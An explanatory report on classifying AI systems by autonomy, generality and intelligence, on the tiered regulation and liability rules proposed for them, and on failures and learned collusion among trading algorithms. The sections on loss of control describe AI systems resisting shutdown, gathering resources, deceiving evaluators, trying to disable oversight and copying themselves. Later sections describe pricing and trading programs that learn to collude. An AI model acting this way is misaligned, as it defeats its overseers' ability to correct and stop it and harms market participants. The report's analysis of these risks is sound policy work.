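# Risks and rules for AI systems strong on only two of autonomy, generality and intelligence

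## What do autonomy, generality and intelligence mean, and which systems have only two?

Researchers and policy writers use autonomy, generality and intelligence to describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and how hard it may be to control. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many steps or consequential actions without significant human oversight. Generality is breadth of scope, which includes handling tasks the system was not specifically trained for and learning new ones. Intelligence here means competence at tasks, which is narrower than its everyday meaning, and it counts as strong when a system matches human experts. A system's capability profile is its strength on each of the three.

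A two-property system is strong on exactly two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Self-driving cars can fit this description, as can chatbots that answer expert questions but take no action, and software assistants that act in many domains but do nothing especially well. Some writers equate the combination of all three properties with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing goal of building machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Two-property systems can still do harm, and the harm depends on which property is missing.

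### The definitions

The scheme took its present form in early 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a policy proposal called *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, followed a month later with a long essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre wanted to replace the usual gloss on AGI, "human-level AI". He argued that people differ too much in their ability at any given mental task for a single human level to exist, and that a machine can be far above people on some dimensions of intelligence and well below them on others. Companies had not settled the matter either. According to leaked documents that Aguirre mentions, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. He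 proposed reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and asking about each word separately.

The two documents define strength on each property in nearly the same words and give the same examples.

| Property | A system is strong on it if it | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention | self-driving vehicles and robots; financial trading bots | GPT-4; image classifiers |
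| Generality | has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4; MuZero | AlphaFold; self-driving vehicles; image generators |
| Intelligence | matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold; MuZero; o3 | GPT-4; Siri |

GPT-4 and the later o3 are language models from OpenAI. Google DeepMind made MuZero, which plays games, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Siri is Apple's voice assistant.

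Under the definition of intelligence, a chess program needs to reach expert level only at chess, whereas a general system has to reach it across a wide range of work. GPT-4 therefore appears as a non-example. On its release it matched or exceeded typical human performance on university entrance and bar exams, but that is a lower standard than expert performance. Aguirre cites results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which human experts averaged 70%. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 56%, and o3 scored 88%.

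### The three circles

Aguirre drew autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles. A system strong on one property sits in the part of that circle outside the other two, and a system strong on two sits where only those two circles overlap. Aguirre labels the small central region, where all three overlap, as the zone of greatest power and risk. A system weak on all three properties lies outside the circles. The Future of Life Institute attaches stricter safety requirements for each additional circle a system falls into.

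*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting of AI scientists in Singapore, soon reprinted the institute's picture, and the contributors kept it in their 2026 revision. They used it to organise research as well as to describe systems. Each circle corresponds to a way of making AI safer: training systems that have little agency, removing risky domains from what a system knows, or capping how competent it becomes.

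Some familiar products have only one of the three properties. AlphaFold is better than any person at predicting how a protein folds, but it does nothing else and takes no action, so it has only intelligence. A robotic lawn mower works unattended and has only autonomy. The *Singapore Consensus* treats both as easy to control. GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, had only generality. It could answer questions, write text and help with simple programming, but the Future of Life Institute judged it inaccurate, inconsistent and poor at reasoning.

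Each of the three overlaps has a clear example too:

- A self-driving car that outperforms any human driver is a narrow autonomous system, strong on autonomy and intelligence but limited to one kind of task. The *Singapore Consensus* considers its risk of escaping human control negligible, because driving is all it can do.
- A model such as o3, answering questions in a plain chat window, is an oracle. It has generality and intelligence and takes no action other than to answer. The word is Aguirre's, for systems that are smart, general and passive.
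- A personal assistant that books flights, fills in forms and sorts email, all with less skill than a human specialist, is a weak general agent. It acts on its own across many domains but below expert competence.

Aguirre expects systems with only two of the properties to have more uses than systems with one, to carry more risk, and to need major effort to manage. He still counts them as tools, but warns that a tool can be dangerous in the way a chainsaw is, rather than the way a pet tiger is.

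### Why placement is a judgement

The examples are clear partly because they were chosen for clarity. The self-driving car in the *Singapore Consensus*, for instance, is a hypothetical future one. A real car counts as strong on intelligence only once it drives as well as a skilled human. Until then it is strong only on autonomy, like the lawn mower. A car might also meet that standard on dry city streets but not in snow, and the definitions don't specify which conditions should count.

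Autonomy raises a similar difficulty. Aguirre lists AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, among systems with intelligence alone, but elsewhere in the same essay he calls programs that win at Go, chess and poker "narrow superhuman agents". A game of Go can last a couple of hundred moves, and AlphaGo chose its own without help, which looks like a many-step task without oversight. Presumably he discounts this because the moves change nothing outside the game, but a reader who applied the wording literally would put AlphaGo in the same region as the self-driving car.

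Both documents classify MuZero as general, but only its training method is. Its engineers trained a separate copy for Go, chess, shogi and each of dozens of video games, and each copy is about as narrow as AlphaFold.

Language models are the most ambiguous case, because the same model can fall in two regions of the diagram. In a chat window, the model is an oracle that produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Engineers can also place it inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in a loop. The model writes out an action, such as a web search or a command to edit a file. The scaffold carries out the action and feeds the result back, and the model chooses its next step, until the task is done or something stops it. This turns the oracle into an agent without retraining the model. A capability profile therefore applies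 to the whole system, including its tools and permissions, and the model's name is only part of the description.

The two founding documents define autonomy differently. The Future of Life Institute says a system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight. Aguirre also counts systems that "can easily be made to perform" them. Under his definition, a highly capable chat model may already be autonomous, since wrapping it in a scaffold takes little work. He still lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although his own notes mention AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 made too many errors to finish long tasks even with a scaffold. If so, his test of autonomy partly depends on competence, and the three properties are less independent than the diagram suggests.

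### Where the leading models of late 2026 stand

Aguirre described existing systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. That description is now out of date, because the leading models of late 2026 are strong on all three properties in many settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the company's newest model did in testing before its November release. It settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced original, working designs for three electronic devices, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form a computer can check. The range of these tasks shows generality, their difficulty shows expert competence, and the 30-hour formalisation was clearly a many-step task.

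More than one company has achieved this. *MKA* (2026) tested four models as agents on professional tasks from start to finish and scored the quality of the work they delivered. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 73.3% overall, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 71.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 69.3%.

People still disagree about whether to call such a system AGI. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick settled on calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that a system is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that look no harder.

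In autumn 2026, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested agents on very long tasks using a computer's command line. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 37 of 77. Length itself makes a task harder because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and mistakes can't be repaired, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. In Aguirre's example, an agent that is 97% reliable per step has only a little over a one-half chance of finishing a 20-step task without an error. Real agents do better than the formula predicts when they notice and fix their mistakes.

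The gap was wider in robotics. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) tested how well general-purpose agents could handle objects by controlling a robot directly. GPT-6 Astra scored 45.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 scored 19.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 15.8. Astra completed every easy short task but only 40% of the hard short ones, on which every other agent scored zero. Models that do expert work on a computer were weak general agents in this setting. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics with Fable 5.2, which came out after these tests, so the scores may soon be out of date.

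Now that frontier systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, most systems with only two of these properties fall into three groups. The most stable group is specialised products, such as driving systems and trading programs, which are narrow because their makers built them for one job.

Other models are deliberately restricted. If a company offers a model that is strong on all three properties without any tools, its customers get an oracle. Developers can also restrict what a model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards remove only a small part of the model's generality, so Fable 5.1 is still a general system.

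Cheaper or poorly built agents make up the remainder. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Opus 5 reached a completion rate of 42% on its first trial for $411, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 27% for $221. Price is an unreliable guide to competence, though, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 28%, at costs of $73 and $168. The benchmark compares agents only with one another, so its results can't establish exactly which ones fall below the level of human experts. They do show that two agents sold at the same time and available for the same uses can differ greatly in competence.

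### Four kinds of harm

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes using an AI system, such as a fraud or a cyberattack. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when an agent deletes the wrong files or a model gives a patient bad advice. Systemic harm comes from widespread use of AI across a society or an economy, for instance when demand for junior staff falls, and it can occur even if every system works as designed.

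Other publications divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, sorts risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places both loss of control and ordinary unreliability under malfunctions. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

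Distinguishing loss of control from accidents matters for two-property systems because the three circles mainly illustrate loss of control. The claim that danger rises toward the centre is most plausible for that kind of harm, since a system needs some skill, breadth and freedom of action to escape the control of the people running it. Misuse does not follow this pattern, and Aguirre notes that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology should probably face closer scrutiny than its profile implies, even if it is narrow and passive and so has only one strong property.

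## What rule has been proposed for systems with two of the three, and why?

In early 2025 the Future of Life Institute and Aguirre proposed the same basic rule, that a developer's duties should grow with the number of the three properties its system has. The developer of a two-property system would have to register it with a national authority to train it, and get official approval of its safety before releasing it. Aguirre also proposed a liability rule, under which developers of systems with all three properties would pay for harm even if they had taken every care, while developers of two-property systems would usually pay only if they were at fault. Both rules rest on an argument about how people could lose control of an AI system.

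### How each property contributes to loss of control

Aguirre argues that almost any goal is easier for an agent to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach if someone switches the agent off. A highly competent agent therefore has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if people gave it a harmless goal such as reducing pollution. Researchers call these aims instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving other goals. They lead to loss of control only if the system can act on them, has suitable means, and succeeds against the people who try to stop it.

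Autonomy lets a system act. A passive system can describe a plan, but a person has to carry it out and can refuse at any step.

Generality gives a system a wide range of abilities and makes them hard for its developers to foresee. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text accurately, and it picked up many abilities that they had neither intended nor predicted. A top chess program, by contrast, only plays chess. No human could predict its moves, but its makers know in advance what kinds of thing it can do.

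A system needs intelligence to deceive an experienced operator or get around a security measure. People would probably catch a clumsy system that tried.

If loss of control requires all three, removing any one of them should prevent it. The argument is most convincing for narrow systems, because a program that can only drive or trade has no way to persuade its operators of anything or to copy itself to another computer. Low intelligence is a less reliable safeguard, because an agent that people catch 99 times out of 100 may still succeed if thousands of copies are running. Aguirre thinks that autonomous general systems at about human level might be manageable, since societies already manage large numbers of clever people with aims of their own. He worries more about what such systems would lead to, because one that is good at AI research could design a better version of itself.

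Passivity has a different weakness, which Aguirre also describes. Removing autonomy stops a system from seizing control, but people can still gradually hand control over to it. A chief executive whose competitors rely on excellent AI advice will feel pressure to rely on it too. If the advice keeps turning out well, the executive may end up just clicking to approve it and no longer really run the company, even though the system has taken no action.

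The evidence for the argument is mostly indirect. Humans are the only known example of all three properties together, so the claim that this combination gives them their power rests on a single case. Aguirre also cites tests in which relatively passive AI systems deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere. These systems must have had some ability to act during the tests, since copying a file is an action. This fits the view that autonomy matters, but also suggests that a little autonomy can be enough for such behavior.

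### Harms that remain

In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay, Aguirre lists dangers that would remain even if nobody built a system with all three properties.

The first risk is misuse. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today could in principle hire chemists, but would struggle to find suitable people and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient AI tool would remove that obstacle. Other tools could impersonate people, which would make fraud more effective and could disrupt public debate and elections. Companies could also use AI to generate content that is addictive to a particular person, or build assistants that steer users toward advertisers.

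Aguirre expects large numbers of people to lose work over a period of years, although fewer than if companies could replace whole jobs with fully capable agents. He also expects some organisations to automate decisions that they shouldn't, such as judicial ones. He says little about accidents, except that AI will sometimes do a worse job than the person it replaces. This is a significant gap, because accidents are the most obvious risk from a trading program or an incompetent assistant.

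He concludes that people can probably manage these dangers, but only while AI tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so his reassurance no longer clearly applies.

### The five tiers

The Future of Life Institute proposed five risk tiers, RT0 to RT4, based on this argument. All systems in a tier would face the same legal requirements. The institute compared the tiers to the five-level classification of drugs in the United States. A month later, Aguirre published a revised version that kept the requirements for training but changed those for deployment.

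| Tier | Which systems | Duties for training | Duties for deployment: Future of Life Institute | Duties for deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak on all three properties | None | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong on one | None | Safety audits by national authorities | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT2 | Strong on two | Register with the developer's national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment, which must show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level | Authorities approve a safety case showing the same, plus independent safety audits |
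| RT3 | Strong on all three | Get a safety and security plan approved in advance | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets required specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus similar specifications and alignment with human values |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited on the same terms | Prohibited on the same terms |

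A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. The audits in both versions include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, both from the outside, as a user could, and with access to its inner workings. From RT1 to RT3, the developer needs approval wherever people can use the system, so a company selling a trading program in ten countries might need approval from ten authorities.

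At RT2 the institute wants a numerical estimate of risk. It points to American nuclear power plants, which can operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. It is hard to say whether anyone can produce such an estimate for an AI system. The table also doesn't define "major harm".

Aguirre's RT2 is stricter than the institute's in one respect, because outside auditors must also test the system. His RT1 is looser, because it would let national authorities decide whether AlphaFold's risk and use justify any requirement, whereas the institute's version would make them audit it wherever biologists use it.

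His broader definition of autonomy makes a bigger difference. The institute places o3 in RT2, as a system with generality and intelligence. Under Aguirre's definition, an o3-like model is already autonomous if it works well in a scaffold, so it would be in RT3. The same chat product could therefore face quite different duties in the two versions.

The leading models of late 2026 belong in RT3 under either version. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, installs and tests software on its own, and scores 98% on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Under the institute's version, OpenAI would have had to prove mathematically that Astra would never resist being turned off. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. Unless the methods have improved enormously,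 the institute's RT3 would in effect ban the release of these models.

The argument about loss of control supports much stricter rules for RT3 than for RT2, but not stricter rules for RT2 than for RT1. If one missing property is enough to prevent loss of control, a system missing two is no safer in that respect. The institute justifies the extra duties by saying that RT2 systems have much greater potential for harm, and Aguirre says that they have more uses and carry more risk. A defender could add that a two-property system needs only one more property to have all three. These are reasonable grounds for the RT2 duties, but they concern harms other than loss of control, or what a system might become.

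### Whether current models exceed the RT4 limit

RT4 is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used to train or run a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. When Aguirre wrote his essay, no one had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train an AI system. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass a tenth of that amount, 10²⁶ FLOP. The group projected that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

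GPT-6 Astra is very close to the limit. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) cites an estimate of almost 10²⁷ operations for its training, over 50 million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives GPT-1's total as 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying that by 50 million gives about 9 × 10²⁶, roughly a tenth below the limit. An outside estimate could easily be wrong by more than that, and companies usually keep the true figures secret, so another model may already have exceeded the limit without the public knowing.

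The answer also depends on what counts as training. Aguirre would include the computing used to prepare data and, if one model learned from another's output, the computing that went into the other model. If OpenAI trained Astra partly on text written by its earlier models, Astra could already be over his limit.

Other leading models are well below the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that computing power tracks capability less closely than people expect. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the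 largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, the cap would miss some very capable systems, and regulators would have to rely on RT3 to cover them.

The limit on running speed is harder to compare with current products. Aguirre estimated that o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in one reasoning test. A competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so matching that speed would take very roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the limit. On his figures for chips at the time, this would require about 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

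### Liability and safe harbours

A licensing system takes years to create. The European Union's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed, and Aguirre feared that AI would advance too quickly for such a slow process. Courts already hold developers liable for some harms, so he suggested making liability stricter for the most dangerous systems while governments worked on the tiers.

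Normally, an injured person has to show that a particular party was at fault. Under strict liability, the developer is responsible for the harm even if it was not at fault. American law applies this standard to activities it considers abnormally dangerous, such as transporting explosives, and to keeping wild animals. Aguirre would apply it to anyone who trains or operates a system with all three properties. Liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could recover the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

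His main reason is that fault is hard to prove when many companies contribute to a system and none of them fully understands how it works. He also expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to worry a large company.

A safe harbour is a condition that, if met, exempts a developer from a stricter form of liability. Aguirre proposes several, and a developer needs only one to return to ordinary liability based on fault:

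- **Small:** the computing used to train and run the system is below a threshold at least ten times lower than the RT4 limits.
- **Weak:** the system performs below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- **Narrow:** it has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
- **Passive:** even after modest modification, it has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control.
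- **Guaranteed:** the developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

The developer would normally claim a safe harbour by submitting a safety case to a government agency or an accredited auditor, but for the first condition, credible estimates of computing would be enough.

That condition now looks like a serious loophole. A threshold ten times lower than 10²⁷ would be 10²⁶, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than that. If lawmakers chose 10²⁶, a company could build a model with all three properties below it and avoid strict liability by reporting the model's training and running figures. Aguirre's wording would allow a lower threshold, and his way of counting would include the computing behind any model that supplied training data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for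 regulating large developers' models, IT之家 reports.

### Three systems under both rules

A program that trades shares on its own, and does so as well as professional traders, has autonomy and intelligence, so it belongs in RT2. Its developer would register it and show that the risk of major harm, such as a market crash, is below the authorised level. Because the program is narrow, the developer could claim a safe harbour, and investors who lost money in a crash would have to prove that someone had been careless. A simple auction-bidding program, which Aguirre describes as autonomous but not especially capable, would be in RT1.

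An oracle is harder to place. The institute would put it in RT2, but in Aguirre's version its tier depends on how easily someone could turn it into an agent, and his safe harbour for passive systems has a similar condition. If modest scaffolding is enough, the oracle goes into RT3 and loses its protection from strict liability, even if its developer sells it only as a chat window. The developer couldn't rely on a removable safeguard either, because Aguirre wants regulators to assume that users will remove safeguards from widely available models, and that even private models will spread unless their security is very good. To qualify, the developer would need a model that is bad at planning or avoids questions about what to do.

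A weak general agent, such as a mediocre personal assistant, would also be in RT2, and its developer could claim the safe harbour for weak systems. If the assistant deleted a customer's business records, the customer would have to show that the developer had been careless. An upgrade to expert competence would move the assistant to RT3 and expose the developer to strict liability, whereas the trading program could improve just as much and remain in RT2.

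### Objections to counting properties

The tiers can penalise improvement. A self-driving car moves from RT1 to RT2 once it drives as well as a skilled human, so the safer car faces the stricter rules. A defender can reply that better cars will drive much further and with less supervision. If a company's new cars crash one-fifth as often per mile but cover fifty times the distance, they will cause ten times as many crashes in total, which gives an authority good reason to ask for a figure. A good car should also meet the required level more easily. These points justify a numerical test for the better car, but they don't explain why the worse one should be exempt. Existing vehicle law would have to cover the worse car, and Aguirre expects that law to keep applying to self-driving cars.

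A related problem is that the safe harbour for weak systems protects agents whose main danger is incompetence. A company might even prefer to keep its agent just below expert level, or to describe the intended tasks so ambitiously that the agent counts as weak. Ordinary liability would still apply, and a court could well find it careless to give an unreliable agent permission to delete files. The company would also need approval for its safety case and would still have its RT2 duties. These protections matter, but Aguirre's own argument for strict liability counts against the exemption. If fault is hard to trace because many companies contribute to an AI system that nobody fully understands, it is just as hard to trace when the system is weak. His example of an exempt system is an assistant that is limited but "capable and trustworthy", so it doesn't address unreliable agents.

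Counting also puts very different systems in the same tier. RT2 includes a trading program that might disrupt a market, an oracle that might help someone make a weapon, and a weak agent that might delete a company's records. The institute's comparison with drug classification suggests one reply, which is that a category can be useful even if it contains quite different substances. The tier sets how much evidence a developer must provide, and the safety case can address each system's particular dangers. The rule would also be simple for companies to follow.

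Counting how many of the three properties a system has doesn't show how easily someone could add the missing one. An engineer can turn some oracles into agents by adding a scaffold, whereas a trading program would need rebuilding to become general. Aguirre's definition of autonomy corrects for this for oracles, but his definitions of generality and intelligence have no similar provision.

The last objection concerns systems that are dangerous because of their subject, such as the narrow, passive virology system for which Aguirre wants closer scrutiny. The count places this system in RT1, below a competent but harmless office assistant, and it would qualify for two safe harbours at once. Aguirre's footnote mentions a former American executive order on AI that made some special provision for biological capabilities. Lawmakers could follow that example by treating the tier set by the count as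 a minimum and adding stricter rules for listed subjects such as virology. They would also need to change the safe harbours, since otherwise the developer would face a higher tier but keep its protection from strict liability. With those changes the scheme could handle the virology system, but it would rely entirely on the list of subjects to do so.

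## How do autonomous trading systems fail, and what holds them in check?

A trading program decides what to buy or sell and sends the orders itself, sometimes thousands of times a second. A good one is a narrow autonomous system. Its owners are unlikely to lose control of it for long, because they can disconnect it, but it can lose a fortune or disrupt a market before they do. Several programs can also learn to profit together at other investors' expense, possibly without anyone noticing.

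### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that autumn. It begins with a fund manager who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling it protects an investor against a fall in share prices.

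The fund manager used a program to make the sale. According to Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th “flash crash”*, the program could sell up to 9% of the whole market's trading volume from the previous minute. The manager could have set a minimum price or told the program to check back after selling a certain amount, but did neither. The sale took about 20 minutes. The fund had apparently made only one sale this large before, partly by hand, and that had taken five hours.

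The instruction was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, which is usually reasonable but was wrong that afternoon. The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. These firms soon tried to resell the contracts, but few outside investors wanted them. The firms' programs therefore traded the same contracts back and forth, and every trade added to the volume. The fund's program responded by selling faster. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a limit of 9% of volume rises from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500, even if nobody new wants to own them.

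The fund's program started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing them bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the difference. Orders waiting to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

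At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and prices steadied and then rose. According to the official findings, reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), the pause gave traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. A person can hardly read a screen in five seconds, so the algorithms probably accounted for much of the effect.

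The pause covered only futures, and a second crisis was starting in individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, almost nobody was left to trade with. Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that certain dealers post because they must always quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

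How much of the crash the fund caused is still disputed. Its program kept selling until 2:51, and it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. The size of the sale can't fully explain the crash. The shortage of buyers and the reactions of other programs also mattered, and there may also have been deliberate manipulation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

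### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, called SMARS, took each customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a series of small decisions:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
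- In 2005 its engineers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had completed a customer's order. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
- In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg.
- A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.

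Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and no one acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already completed.

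Senior staff noticed very early that an internal account was filling up with shares, but they couldn't tell where the shares were coming from. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

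Knight's system traded so fast that its losses depended on how long people took to understand the problem. They noticed it within minutes but needed much longer to understand it. Knight's intentions were fine, but one server was running the wrong software. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the fund's program correctly followed a bad instruction.

Neither program was very competent. A skilled trader with $4.1 billion to sell would have slowed down when the price collapsed. Both programs were strong on autonomy but probably not on intelligence, so they would fall in RT1 under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, below the tier for two-property systems. A more competent program would probably have handled the fund's sale better, but it would not have prevented Knight's mistake, since an expert program can also be left off one server. Programs that learn for themselves add a danger that these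 two could not have posed.

### Learned collusion

Companies collude when they keep prices high instead of competing. Usually they have to talk to each other to arrange this, which is illegal. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without communicating, because each company expects its rivals to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at this on their own. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry *Q(s, a)* estimates the long-run profit from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each round the program updates the entry for what it just did:

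*Q(s, a)* ← (1 − α) *Q(s, a)* + α [*profit* + δ · max *Q(s′, a′)*]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, δ sets how much future profit counts, and the last term is the program's highest value estimate for its next situation, *s′*. In the main experiment, two such programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each round they chose from 15 prices, using only information about what both had charged the round before. They chose mostly at random at first and gradually relied more on their estimates. They were not programmed to cooperate.

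The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is a monopoly. Pairs of programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. The figure fell with more competitors, but was still about 0.5 with four programs. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, both earned less for several rounds, and then they returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which rules out the simpler explanation that they had failed to learn how to compete.

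The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and no real company would wait that long. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) weakened this objection by giving the pricing decisions to language models, which reached high prices much faster because they were already trained. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went.

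*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several Q-learning traders have private information about an asset's value. Other investors trade partly at random, and a dealer sets the price in response to all the orders. If the informed traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price close to the true value and leaves little profit. Each of them earns more if they all hold back, because the price then stays wrong for longer. The AI traders learned to hold back in two different ways.

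One route resembles the price wars in the earlier study. When the price suggests that someone has traded too heavily, the programs all trade heavily for a while, which wipes out everyone's profit, and then go back to trading with restraint. This works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't tell a rival's move from noise.

The researchers call the other route to collusion "artificial stupidity". When a heavy trade loses a lot of money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is and stops trying it, so the estimate is never corrected. An estimate raised by good luck is soon corrected, because the program repeats whatever seems to work. Programs with the same bias all become too cautious, and their shared caution is profitable. This route still works in noisy markets, where punishment fails. Making trading programs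 more sophisticated could therefore remove one cause of collusion while strengthening the other.

Dou and Goldstein have more recently studied AI that plans ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) reported their finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. Economists have long known that a speculator can exploit such investors by buying early, letting the rising price attract them, and selling to them before it drops. Programs that coordinated to do this would make prices swing, whereas the collusion in the earlier paper keeps trading unusually restrained.

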